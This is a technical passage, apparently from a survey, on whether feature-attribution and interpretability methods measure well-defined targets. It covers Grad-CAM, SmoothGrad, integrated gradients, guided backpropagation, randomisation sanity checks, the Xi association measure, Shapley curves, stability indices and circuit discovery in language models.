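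The exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies each position by its own gradient before adding up the maps. In the example with two positions, it gives 6 to the top and 0 to the bottom. It scored 0% in the experiment, but it also blanked out the lower 61% of every picture, including areas the network could use. A unit in a late layer responds to a large area of the image, and enlarging the heat map does not show how large that area is.

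Without a target, we can't say how bright Grad-CAM's map should be on the visible animal. But any positive score in the unseen part of the image is wrong under every target that gives unused features zero, so these experiments can show that the map contains an error even though they don't determine what Grad-CAM measures.

### Gradients, kinks and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient has a clear target, the slopes of the model at the input, but these slopes do not always exist. Most image networks use ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, but it has no slope at 0. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that a ReLU network still has a gradient at almost every input.

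A ReLU has no slope at 0, so software follows a convention there, usually setting the slope to 0. This can give a wrong answer even where the whole function has a slope. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is just x, with slope 1 everywhere, but the convention gives 0 at x = 0. Such inputs are rare, so a bigger practical problem is that the slope changes suddenly across a kink, which can give two nearly identical images very different explanations.

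SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with added normal noise g. For a ReLU network, this average has a simple meaning, because

E[ ∇f(x + g) ] = ∇ E[ f(x + g) ]

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original model's average output around x. The smoothed model has no kinks, so its gradient exists everywhere. For a single ReLU, the SmoothGrad target at 0 is ½, the probability that the noise is positive. With 50 noisy copies, the standard error is about 0.07, and it shrinks with more copies.

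SmoothGrad therefore meets all three criteria for ReLU networks if the user wants the slope of the smoothed model. That slope depends on the amount of noise and can differ a lot from the original slope. For x³ at x = 1, it was 6 instead of 3. The equation also requires a model without jumps. A decision tree has slope 0 almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for it, even though the smoothed tree has nonzero slopes.

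### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify integrated gradients, which they invented. The axioms require that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), that a feature the model ignores scores 0, and that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. They also require that a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of the models' scores, and that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. The program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. It draws no random samples, and comparing the total of the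 scores with f(x) − f(x′) provides a check on its accuracy.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For the refused loan applicant, a baseline of zero income and zero debt gives the scores (6, −1), while a baseline of the average applicant gives (−2, 1). A feature that equals its baseline always scores 0, so with a black baseline, a blackbird's black feathers score 0 even if the model relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues describe several remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline or over many training images. Drawing those images at random reintroduces sampling error.

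The axioms do not determine the method as fully as Sundararajan and colleagues claimed. They said that only path methods, which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy four of the axioms, and they cited a theorem about dividing costs. That theorem assumes that a customer who demands more never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false if the paths can never turn back, as in the cost theorem.

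For example, take f = x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (0.5, 1). A path could go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and back to (0.5, 1). x₂ gets a score of 1 on the second leg, and x₁ gets −0.5 on the third, where it falls by 0.5 while x₂ is 1. The scores correctly add up to f(0.5, 1) = 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative score although increasing it never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an extra axiom that forbids such scores. The axioms still allow averages over many different paths, so someone has to choose the path as well as the baseline.

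Integrated gradients can also fail to exist when the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink of a ReLU network. Usually the line only crosses kinks at a finite number of points, and *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) points out that these do not affect the integral. But take f = max(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along the line, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on it. The usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0 gives the scores (0, 1) if the network computes f as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but (1, 0) if it computes f as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The axioms require (½, ½) for both networks. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids the problem by stating the properties only for models that are smooth along the path.

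Such ties can occur in ordinary image networks, because many take the maximum over small blocks, and the candidates can be exactly equal in a patch of uniform colour. Near a tie, integrated gradients exists but is unstable. For example, the input (1, 0.99) gets the scores (1, 0), while (0.99, 1) gets (0, 1).

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a more stable version. At each step along the path, it divides the change in output among the features with weights

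wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a setting. On average, they found it about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, but only 0.44% better on tests that rank pixels by importance. Part of the stability comes from spreading the scores more evenly, and as τ grows, every pixel's score approaches the same value. The weights are also never zero. If f = x₁ and the model ignores x₂, the recommended τ of 3 gives x₂ about 42% of the change in output. The new method is therefore more stable than integrated gradients but gives up one of its axioms.

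### Maps that reproduce the image

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, but also replaces negative values with 0 at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a three-layer image network with random weights, the map approaches the input image itself as the number of filters grows, whichever class the user asks about.

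A ReLU is active only if its filter points roughly in the same direction as its input image patch. Averaging many random filters that meet this condition cancels their other components and leaves the patch. Guided backpropagation computes such an average because it adds the active filters with weights that are never negative. The plain gradient uses weights of both signs, so the patch cancels too, leaving noise.

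In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained network classified it as a "busby". The plain gradient changed considerably, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same map, so the method is very consistent but mostly reflects the picture rather than the network's classification.

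Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause for a similar failure in layer-wise relevance propagation. The version that uses only positive contributions multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries at each layer, and after many such multiplications almost all starting scores end up in the same proportions. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. The starting scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer, and (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) after three, so the map barely depends on the class it was supposed to explain.

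Sixt and colleagues observed this in practice. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT still depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix, and it lost that dependence when they removed the mixing. Plain gradients do not have this problem.

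Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain both kinds of method with one theory. They show that discarding negative terms makes the map resemble the input, and suggest reading such maps as the information in the image that the network used, which would give the maps a target after all. But their main theorem, like Nie and colleagues', concerns a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, yet its map resembles the whole image, so we cannot infer from the resemblance what information a network used.

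### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), made these failures widely known. It proposes two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights did. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked like the bird in the input image after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map.

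However, failing the first test is not conclusive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that if a picture contains only a digit, a trained and a random network may both respond to the digit, in which case a correct method would give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This is compatible with the earlier results because guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, which can learn to filter out the irrelevant object.

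Passing a randomization check can also be weak evidence that a method is correct. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible score on a common measure of change, so a program that returned random dots would pass easily. They also explain why a good method may score worse. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. A correct explanation therefore gives the lake a score of 0 both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

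Grad-CAM passes both tests but highlights regions the network cannot use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, although Yona and Greenfeld's example suggests that they are not even necessary for a single task.

Researchers in 2026 still run the weight test, often alongside other diagnostics. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it this way and reports that a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers received random weights. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, includes a weight test on 40 apple images. Randomising only the classifier reduced the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad.

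The result can depend heavily on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that RISE maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of almost 1, although the ranking of the patches had changed. RISE's large background score would produce this effect. In the example with p = 0.8, a map of A, B, C and one ignored patch has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a flat map. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar effect for LIME and KernelSHAP, whose maps ranked the pixels differently after randomisation but kept a correlation of about 0.86 on a measure of local edges. This happens because both methods cut the image into the same patches whatever the network has learned.

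## Importance measures for which guarantees have been proved

Most of the methods so far explain a trained model. A feature's importance can also be a property of the process that produced the data, such as how much an applicant's income reveals about whether they will repay a loan. The sample is then the dataset, so more data improves the estimate, as in ordinary statistics. The Xi method, Ghidini's model case for her criteria, starts from a measure of this kind. Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues developed it for categorical outcomes in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association* (2023).

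### The Xi method

The importance of feature j is the average distance between the distribution of the outcome and its distribution given the feature:

ξⱼ = E[ ζ( p, p(Xⱼ) ) ]

Here p lists the probability of each outcome, p(Xⱼ) lists the same probabilities among cases that share the feature's value, and ζ is any measure of distance that is zero only when the two lists are equal. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers own their homes, and 10% of owners and 30% of renters default. Over all borrowers, the probabilities of default and repayment are (0.2, 0.8), and among owners they are (0.1, 0.9). The absolute differences add up to 0.2 for owners and also for renters, so home ownership has an importance of 0.2. With squared differences, it would be 0.02. The calculation doesn't require the outcomes to have a natural order, so it also works for labels like "cat", "tiger" and "rabbit".

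This target always exists for both distances, because neither can exceed 2. Conditioning on an exact income is not a problem, because the target is an average over all incomes. The definition does not require removing or redrawing features, so it never involves impossible combinations of them. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the importance is zero if and only if the feature and the outcome are independent.

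To estimate it, the program cuts the feature's range into K bins and measures the distance between the distribution of outcomes in each bin and the distribution in the whole dataset. It then averages these distances, weighting each bin by its number of cases. If a feature has only a few possible values, each value can be its own bin.

Borgonovo and colleagues test the estimator on an example with a known answer. Two independent features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if their sum is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Given X₁ = x, the outcome is 1 with probability x, while its overall probability of being 1 is ½. Summed over the two outcome values, the absolute differences between the conditional and overall probabilities are |1 − 2x|, which averages ½, and the squared differences are 2(x − ½)², which averages 1/6.

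The number of bins affects the estimate in two ways. Wide bins blur the feature and make the estimate too low, while narrow bins contain few cases, and chance differences between them make it too high. For the squared distance and N independent cases, the expected estimate is approximately

(1/6)(1 − 1/K²) + K/(3N)

With N = 10,000 this gives:

| Bins | Cases per bin | Expected estimate (true value 0.167) |
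|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.500 |

In the experiment, also with 10,000 cases, the estimates were stable between 20 and 900 bins. The upper limit would probably be lower with random sampling, because the experiment used a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points more evenly.

The consistency theorem requires a distance that is bounded and continuous. For a feature with finitely many values, the estimate converges to the target as N grows. For a continuous feature, N first goes to infinity with the bins held fixed, and then the bins become finer. The order matters because with one case per bin, the estimate in the example converges to ½ instead of 1/6.

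Nobody can take the first limit in practice, and Borgonovo and colleagues fix K at 10 in their applications. With K fixed, the estimate converges to the importance of the binned feature, which can be quite different from that of the original feature. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 whenever its second decimal digit is even. The feature determines the outcome completely. But with ten equal bins, half of the cases in every bin have outcome 1, so the estimate converges to 0.

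The estimate is also too high for irrelevant features, because distances can't be negative. With 2,000 cases, ten bins and two equally common outcomes, an unrelated feature scores about 0.05 on average when distance is measured by absolute differences. The bootstrap can reduce this bias. If sampling noise adds b to the original estimate, resampling the data adds roughly another b, so the bootstrap average is too high by about 2b. Subtracting the bootstrap average from twice the original estimate then removes the bias. The formula printed in the paper swaps the original estimate and the bootstrap average, which would triple the bias, so this step is worth checking when implementing the method.

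### Intervals and slow convergence

Consistency alone gives no margin of error, and Ghidini leaves a proof that the estimates follow a bell curve to future work. For the squared distance, Kim, Moon and Jung (2026), in *An association measure for mixed-type variables*, have since supplied one for a closely related estimator. Their measure is

ξ′ = ( E[ Σ P(Y = k | X)² ] − Σ P(Y = k)² ) / ( 1 − Σ P(Y = k)² )

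where the sums run over the possible outcomes k. A line of algebra shows that the numerator equals the Xi method's importance with squared differences. The denominator rescales it so that 1 means the feature determines the outcome.

The numerator is also the probability that two cases with the same feature value have the same outcome, minus the probability that two random cases do. Real data rarely contain two cases with exactly the same income, so Kim and colleagues sort the cases by income and count how often neighbours have the same outcome, which requires no bins. In the example with two features, neighbours match with probability x² + (1 − x)², which averages 2/3, while random pairs match half the time. The numerator is therefore 1/6, and ξ′ is 1/3.

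Kim and colleagues prove that this estimator converges, that its errors are asymptotically normal, and that a variance formula gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. They do not assume that the outcome's probability changes smoothly with the feature. In the second-decimal-digit example with 10,000 cases, only about 1% of neighbours fall on different sides of a boundary, so the estimate is about 0.98, while the binned estimate is close to 0.

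Similar guarantees exist for other kinds of outcome. *Global sensitivity analysis via optimal transport* measures importance by the cost of moving probability from one distribution to another, and proves that its estimates from a given dataset are consistent. For outcomes that are ordinary numbers, a popular choice is Sourav Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, which converges to 0 if the outcome is independent of the feature and to 1 if the outcome is a function of the feature. It should not be used on categories coded as numbers, because its value can change with the coding. In an example from Kim and colleagues, it was 0.971 under one coding and 0.788 under another.

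Consistent estimates can still converge slowly. Chatterjee (2023), in *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association*, extends the coefficient to several variables at once and tests it on random points on a sphere. One variable is the pair of angles that locates a point, and the other is its three coordinates. The angles determine the coordinates, so the true value is 1. Over 1,000 simulations at each of the first two sample sizes, and further simulations at the third, the results were:

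| Cases | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Gap to the true value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.617 | 0.049 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.865 | 0.009 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.957 | 0.002 | 21 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of about three each time the sample grows tenfold. If this continued, reaching 0.99 would take nearly 200,000 cases. The random scatter shrinks faster than the gap, so as the sample grows, an interval based on the standard deviation would miss the true value by a larger multiple of its width. These figures are for several variables at once, where neighbours are far apart. The one-feature version should have less bias.

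The one-feature version has a different weakness: it detects weak associations poorly. Chatterjee reports that the weakest association it can detect shrinks like n^(−1/4) as the number of cases n grows, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard tests. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 cases a standard test could detect an association of strength 0.01, while this coefficient could detect only associations of strength 0.1 or more.

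Measuring one feature at a time also misses interactions. Suppose the outcome is whether two fair coins land differently. Each coin is independent of the outcome and so has an importance of 0, although together they determine it. The Xi method can measure the two coins jointly, but doing this for continuous features requires much more data. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, 10,000 cases with 25 bins per feature leave 400 cases in each bin for one feature, but only 16 in each combination of bins for a pair.

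### Importance as lost accuracy

Another way to include interactions is to define importance by how much worse the best possible forecast becomes without a feature. Let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with features x, which is the best forecast under squared error, and let m₋ⱼ be the best forecast without feature j. The importance is

E[ (Y − m₋ⱼ)² ] − E[ (Y − m)² ]

The Sobol-MDA estimates this quantity for random forests, but its definition does not depend on a particular model. Suppose the outcome is 2 × income − debt plus noise with variance 4, and the two features are independent with standard deviations of 1. The best forecast using both features has an expected squared error of 4. The error rises to 8 without income and to 5 without debt, so income has an importance of 4 and debt has an importance of 1.

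To estimate this, a lender can train one model with income and another without it, and compare their errors on loans that neither model has seen. The result depends on two imperfect models, but less than one might fear. For any fitted model f,

E[ (Y − f)² ] = E[ (Y − m)² ] + E[ (f − m)² ]

so only the square of the model's error enters. If f is typically 0.1 away from the best forecast, its measured loss is too high by only 0.01. With 10,000 unseen loans, the sampling error of income's importance is about 0.1, so the model's imperfection hardly matters and the ordinary margin of error, about 0.2, is reasonable. If f were typically off by 0.5, the loss would be too high by 0.25, and the interval could easily miss the target. In general, the model's error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Flexible methods can achieve this for reasonably smooth relationships with few features, but not in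 every problem.

The interval fails in the case that people most want to test, when a feature has no importance. The two best forecasts are then identical, so their losses cancel case by case and the usual standard error tends to zero. The remaining difference comes mostly from the error of the two fitted models. One remedy is to measure the two losses on separate halves of the unseen loans. The noise then no longer cancels, and in the example the standard error is about 0.11. This restores a usable test but makes small importances harder to detect.

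Shapley values can also describe the process instead of a model. Let v(S) be the average outcome among cases that share the applicant's values of the features in S. The usual formula then gives each feature a score at every input, and the resulting function is called a Shapley curve. It is the conditional Shapley value of the best forecast m. Estimating a whole curve takes much more data than estimating one number. For functions with two continuous derivatives and d features, the error of the best possible estimator of m shrinks like n^(−2/(4+d)), where n is the number of cases. With ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, compared with four times for a simple average.

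Marginal Shapley values, permutation importance and partial dependence plots sometimes have no counterpart in the process. In the earlier example of a form that asks the same question twice, the fitted model returns a number for the answers (1, 0), but nobody submits those answers, so there is no average outcome for m to equal. A method that evaluates m at such inputs has no target without an added assumption about what would happen there.

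### Counting the error from training

If the target does exist, a trained model can be an instrument for estimating it, but then the randomness of training is part of the measurement error. For permutation importance, the total error is

estimate − value for the process =

(estimate − exact value for this model)

\+ (exact value for this model − average over training sets)

\+ (average over training sets − value for the process)

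The first part comes from a finite test set, the second from the particular data used in training, and the third is bias.

Suppose the lender fits a linear formula to 100 loans from the process above. The true weight on income is 2, and the fitted weight is 2.2, with a standard error of 0.2. Scrambling income adds 2w² to the squared error for a weight of w, so the exact importance is 9.68 for this model and 8 for the process. A test set of a million loans would give a very narrow interval around 9.68, which is correct for the model but excludes the value for the process. Over many training sets of this size, the importance would average about 8.08 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so almost all of the error comes from variation between training sets.

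The lender can measure this part by resampling the 100 loans with repeats allowed, refitting the formula and recalculating the importance. After many rounds, the spread of the results will be roughly 1.6. It would be a mistake to divide that spread by the square root of the number of refits, which gives 0.05 for 1,000 refits, because every refit relies on the same 100 loans and only new loans can make the estimate that precise.

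Ghidini seems to argue both for and against including this variation in an explanation's margin of error. She calls it essential to know how explanations vary across training sets, but later argues that uncertainty about the model should be dealt with before anyone explains it. The second view is reasonable if the explanation concerns the lender's current formula, whose weight is 2.2 even though other loans might have given a different one, but not if the lender wants to learn about borrowers.

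### Explaining the data or explaining the model

One objection to all of these measures is that they describe the world rather than the model in use. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why the lender's model refused it, and that model may have learned the wrong relationship or ignored a useful feature.

The Xi method offers a partial answer, because its formula also works when the model's predictions replace the real outcomes. Borgonovo and colleagues call the scores from real outcomes pre-hoc, since they require no model, and the scores from predictions post-hoc. The consistency theorem covers both kinds of score. Ghidini's thesis, *From post hoc explanations to Bayesian nonparametric models*, therefore presents the method as a way to define post-hoc explanations.

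Borgonovo and colleagues propose comparing the two sets of scores to check whether a model has learned the relationships in the data. They trained a random forest to predict the quality of 4,898 wines from 11 chemical properties, and it got 66% of the test cases right. The correlation between the two rankings of the properties was 0.955. For a neural network that recognised items of clothing with 94% accuracy, the correlation was 0.997. The scores for single classes were easy to interpret. The most important pixels showed the absence of sleeves for T-shirts and the gap between the legs for trousers.

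But agreement between the scores does not show that the model uses the features as the scores suggest. The post-hoc scores depend only on which predictions occur with which feature values in real data. If two features are exact copies and the model uses only one, both get the same score. In this respect the scores resemble conditional Shapley values and have the same strengths and weaknesses.

A large difference between a model's scores and those of the data can also be misleading, because a predicted label discards the probability behind it. Borgonovo and colleagues say that if a model fits well but its scores differ greatly from those of the data, it has not picked up the same relationships. In the example of home ownership, however, 90% of owners and 70% of renters repay, so the most accurate classifier possible predicts repayment for everyone. Home ownership therefore has an importance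 of 0 for the classifier, but 0.2 in the data. The same effect appears to some extent in the wine experiment, where the forest predicted one of the rarer quality grades only 12 times in more than 2,500 test cases, and every property scored close to zero for that grade. Comparing predicted probabilities instead of labels would avoid the problem.

The post-hoc scores can also differ from measures of what the model relies on. For the wines, the Xi method ranked density among the three most important properties, but permutation importance ranked it much lower. This would be expected if density is informative about quality but the forest can get most of the same information from other properties, such as alcohol. In a third experiment, a simple classifier had to identify which of eight religious texts an excerpt came from. Permutation importance was zero for all of the roughly 8,300 words, since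 scrambling a single rare word hardly changes any prediction. The Xi method still found informative words, such as "tao" for the *Tao Te Ching*.

Ghidini responds to the objection by arguing that people should understand the process that generated the data before they try to understand the model. She does not fully accept the common claim that an explanation of the process is the ground truth for an explanation of the model. She thinks it is useful for revealing where the two differ. This works well for a developer, who can investigate a feature that matters in the data but not in the predictions. It does not help the refused applicant, who may learn that income generally predicts repayment but not how this model used their income.

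Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) go further than Ghidini and propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. They are concerned about suppressor variables, which help a model without being informative themselves. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. The second reading is independent of the signal, so the Xi method gives it a score of 0, but its permutation importance is high because the model needs it. It would be wrong to conclude from the high score that the second reading contains information about the signal, and disconnecting the second sensor because of the zero would ruin the predictions. The condition also has to allow for associations that appear only when features are combined,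 or it would exclude both coins in the earlier example.

### Equally accurate models

The guarantees in this section hold because the target, unlike an explanation of the model itself, does not depend on which model training happens to produce. As the training data grow, a good learning algorithm's predictions approach the best forecast m on inputs that occur, but not necessarily on other inputs. An explanation converges along with the predictions only if small changes in the predictions always cause small changes in the explanation. Miroshnikov and colleagues' theorem guarantees this for conditional Shapley values, but marginal values can differ widely between models with almost the same predictions, as the near-duplicate measurements showed.

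Suppose two features are exact copies, and the best forecast is their sum. Every model of the form

w x₁ + (2 − w) x₂

then makes the same predictions on all real data, so no amount of data favours one value of w over another. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the features are identical. The difference between the two random starting weights therefore survives training, and two runs with different starting weights can give quite different marginal explanations forever. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights would make w converge to 1. The explanation would then converge as well, but its limit would come from the penalty and not from the data.

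When features are almost equal, the explanation can converge very slowly. For example, the near-duplicate measurements described earlier might have errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the outcome might be their sum plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 cases, an ordinary regression's predictions are typically off by only 0.014, but each of its two weights is typically off by 0.7. It takes a million cases to reduce the error in the weights to 0.07, so a lender who judged the explanation by the accuracy of the predictions would trust it far too early.

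One approach is to explain all the accurate models together. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the smallest and largest reliance on a feature among the models in some class that predict about equally well. For the exact copies, if w can be anything from 0 to 2 and both features have a variance of 1, the increase in squared error when x₁ is scrambled ranges from 0 to 8. This range is well defined even though no single importance is. However, it depends on the class of models, and it would have no upper limit if the weights were unbounded. It also doesn't provide the precise answer that people usually want from an explanation.

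A different response is to measure stability directly. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a reliability index as

1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the expected distance between an explanation and the explanation after a small change. The change can be noise in the input, a redundant feature, a shift in the data or an update of the model. The index is 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as the changes become large.

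For changes to the input, Sengupta and colleagues require the explanation to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a constant C such that moving the input by any distance moves the explanation by at most C times that distance. Several methods in the earlier sections fail this condition. LIME's scores jump at the edge of a bin, and a counterfactual can jump from one side of the input to the other. Integrated gradients fails near a tie. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), the two nearly identical inputs require a C of at least 100, and the required C grows without limit as the inputs get closer together.

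The condition for model updates is weaker than it looks. It requires the index to approach 1 when a series of changes makes Δ approach 0, for instance as successive updates to the model's parameters shrink. This follows directly from the index's definition, 1/(1 + Δ), so the harder question is whether Δ does approach 0. Training schedules also commonly shrink the updates. With the two copied features, the updates approach zero wherever the weights settle, so the explanation will look stable within each run even if two runs disagree completely. The index can also compare different random seeds, which would detect the disagreement.

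In experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, gradient-based and Shapley-based explanations were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence were consistently more reliable. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a score for the whole dataset barely changes when someone perturbs a single input. The index also depends on the units of the scores if it uses ordinary distance. An explanation that typically moves by 1 has an index of 0.5, but dividing all its scores by 100 raises the index to 0.99. A program that returned the same scores for every input and every model would have no drift. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a complement to tests of correctness, not a replacement.

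## Circuits and learned features inside language models

Researchers also try to explain a language model by what happens inside it. The model holds a list of numbers for each word and passes these lists through a stack of components. Attention heads move information between words, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each word separately. A **circuit** is a small set of these components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one task. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the kind of text in which it is active, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency.

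Bordt and colleagues extend their statistical view to methods that look inside a network. SHAP applies the same formula to every model, whereas researchers using these methods search for a quantity that is informative about the particular network. A second search might find something else, so Ghidini's criteria apply to the search as well as to its result.

### One circuit or many

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they read each neuron as a logic gate, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average. For example, XOR can be read as "A or B, but not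 both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which copies the activity of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. If the match is right, the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

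As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not remove the problem.

These counts probably include many trivial differences, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But preferring the smallest circuit does not always leave just one. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and returns the larger value. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the output, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule about simplicity can distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar symmetry to make this point.

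Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, a small language model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a few connections that solve the task when all others are set to zero, and penalised connections that an earlier search had chosen. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both always preferred the right name, and they shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

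The circuits from 20 searches shared only 11 connections, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets of connections, each the size of these circuits, would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone gave it 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The model therefore seems to depend on the three jointly, although no single connection is indispensable. Circuits that avoid all three exist only if one splits the task by the order of the names.

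Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits should be common if the output is roughly a sum of contributions from the connections, because there are far more subsets of connections than distinguishable sums. With 30 connections that each contribute between 0 and 1, there are over a billion subsets, but their sums all lie between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the sums of more than 35,000 subsets. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, such small differences in the sum do not change the model's answer.

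Different circuits may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy the word that had followed a sequence when it first appeared. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared about 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 38%, so the low overlap is little evidence of specialisation by frequency. Connections found only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and in the four larger models the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

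In this task, at least, much of the variation comes from connections that the search could have either kept or dropped. Researchers could therefore report the connections that most searches keep, or the whole set of equally good circuits, as with tied counterfactuals, since both are better defined than "the circuit for copying".

### What a circuit should equal

Two targets are common, and they can disagree. The first is a score for each component e, its average effect:

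μₑ = E[ output with e's activity taken from an altered prompt − output on the original prompt ]

The altered prompt might replace one name with another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats this average as the quantity that many circuit-finding programs implicitly estimate. The second target is the small circuit whose output stays closest to the model's when we replace everything outside the circuit.

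In the network with two copies of its input, replacing either h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect when the input is 1, because the other still returns 1. Both components therefore score 0, and a program that keeps the highest scorers may drop both, although a working circuit needs one of them. A program that removes components one by one would detect, after removing h₁, that the circuit needs h₂.

The same difference may matter in real models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG, which uses gradients to approximate each connection's effect separately, with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. They attribute the gap to EAP-IG choosing connections that do not form a working circuit.

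The score also depends on which connections are kept during the test. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

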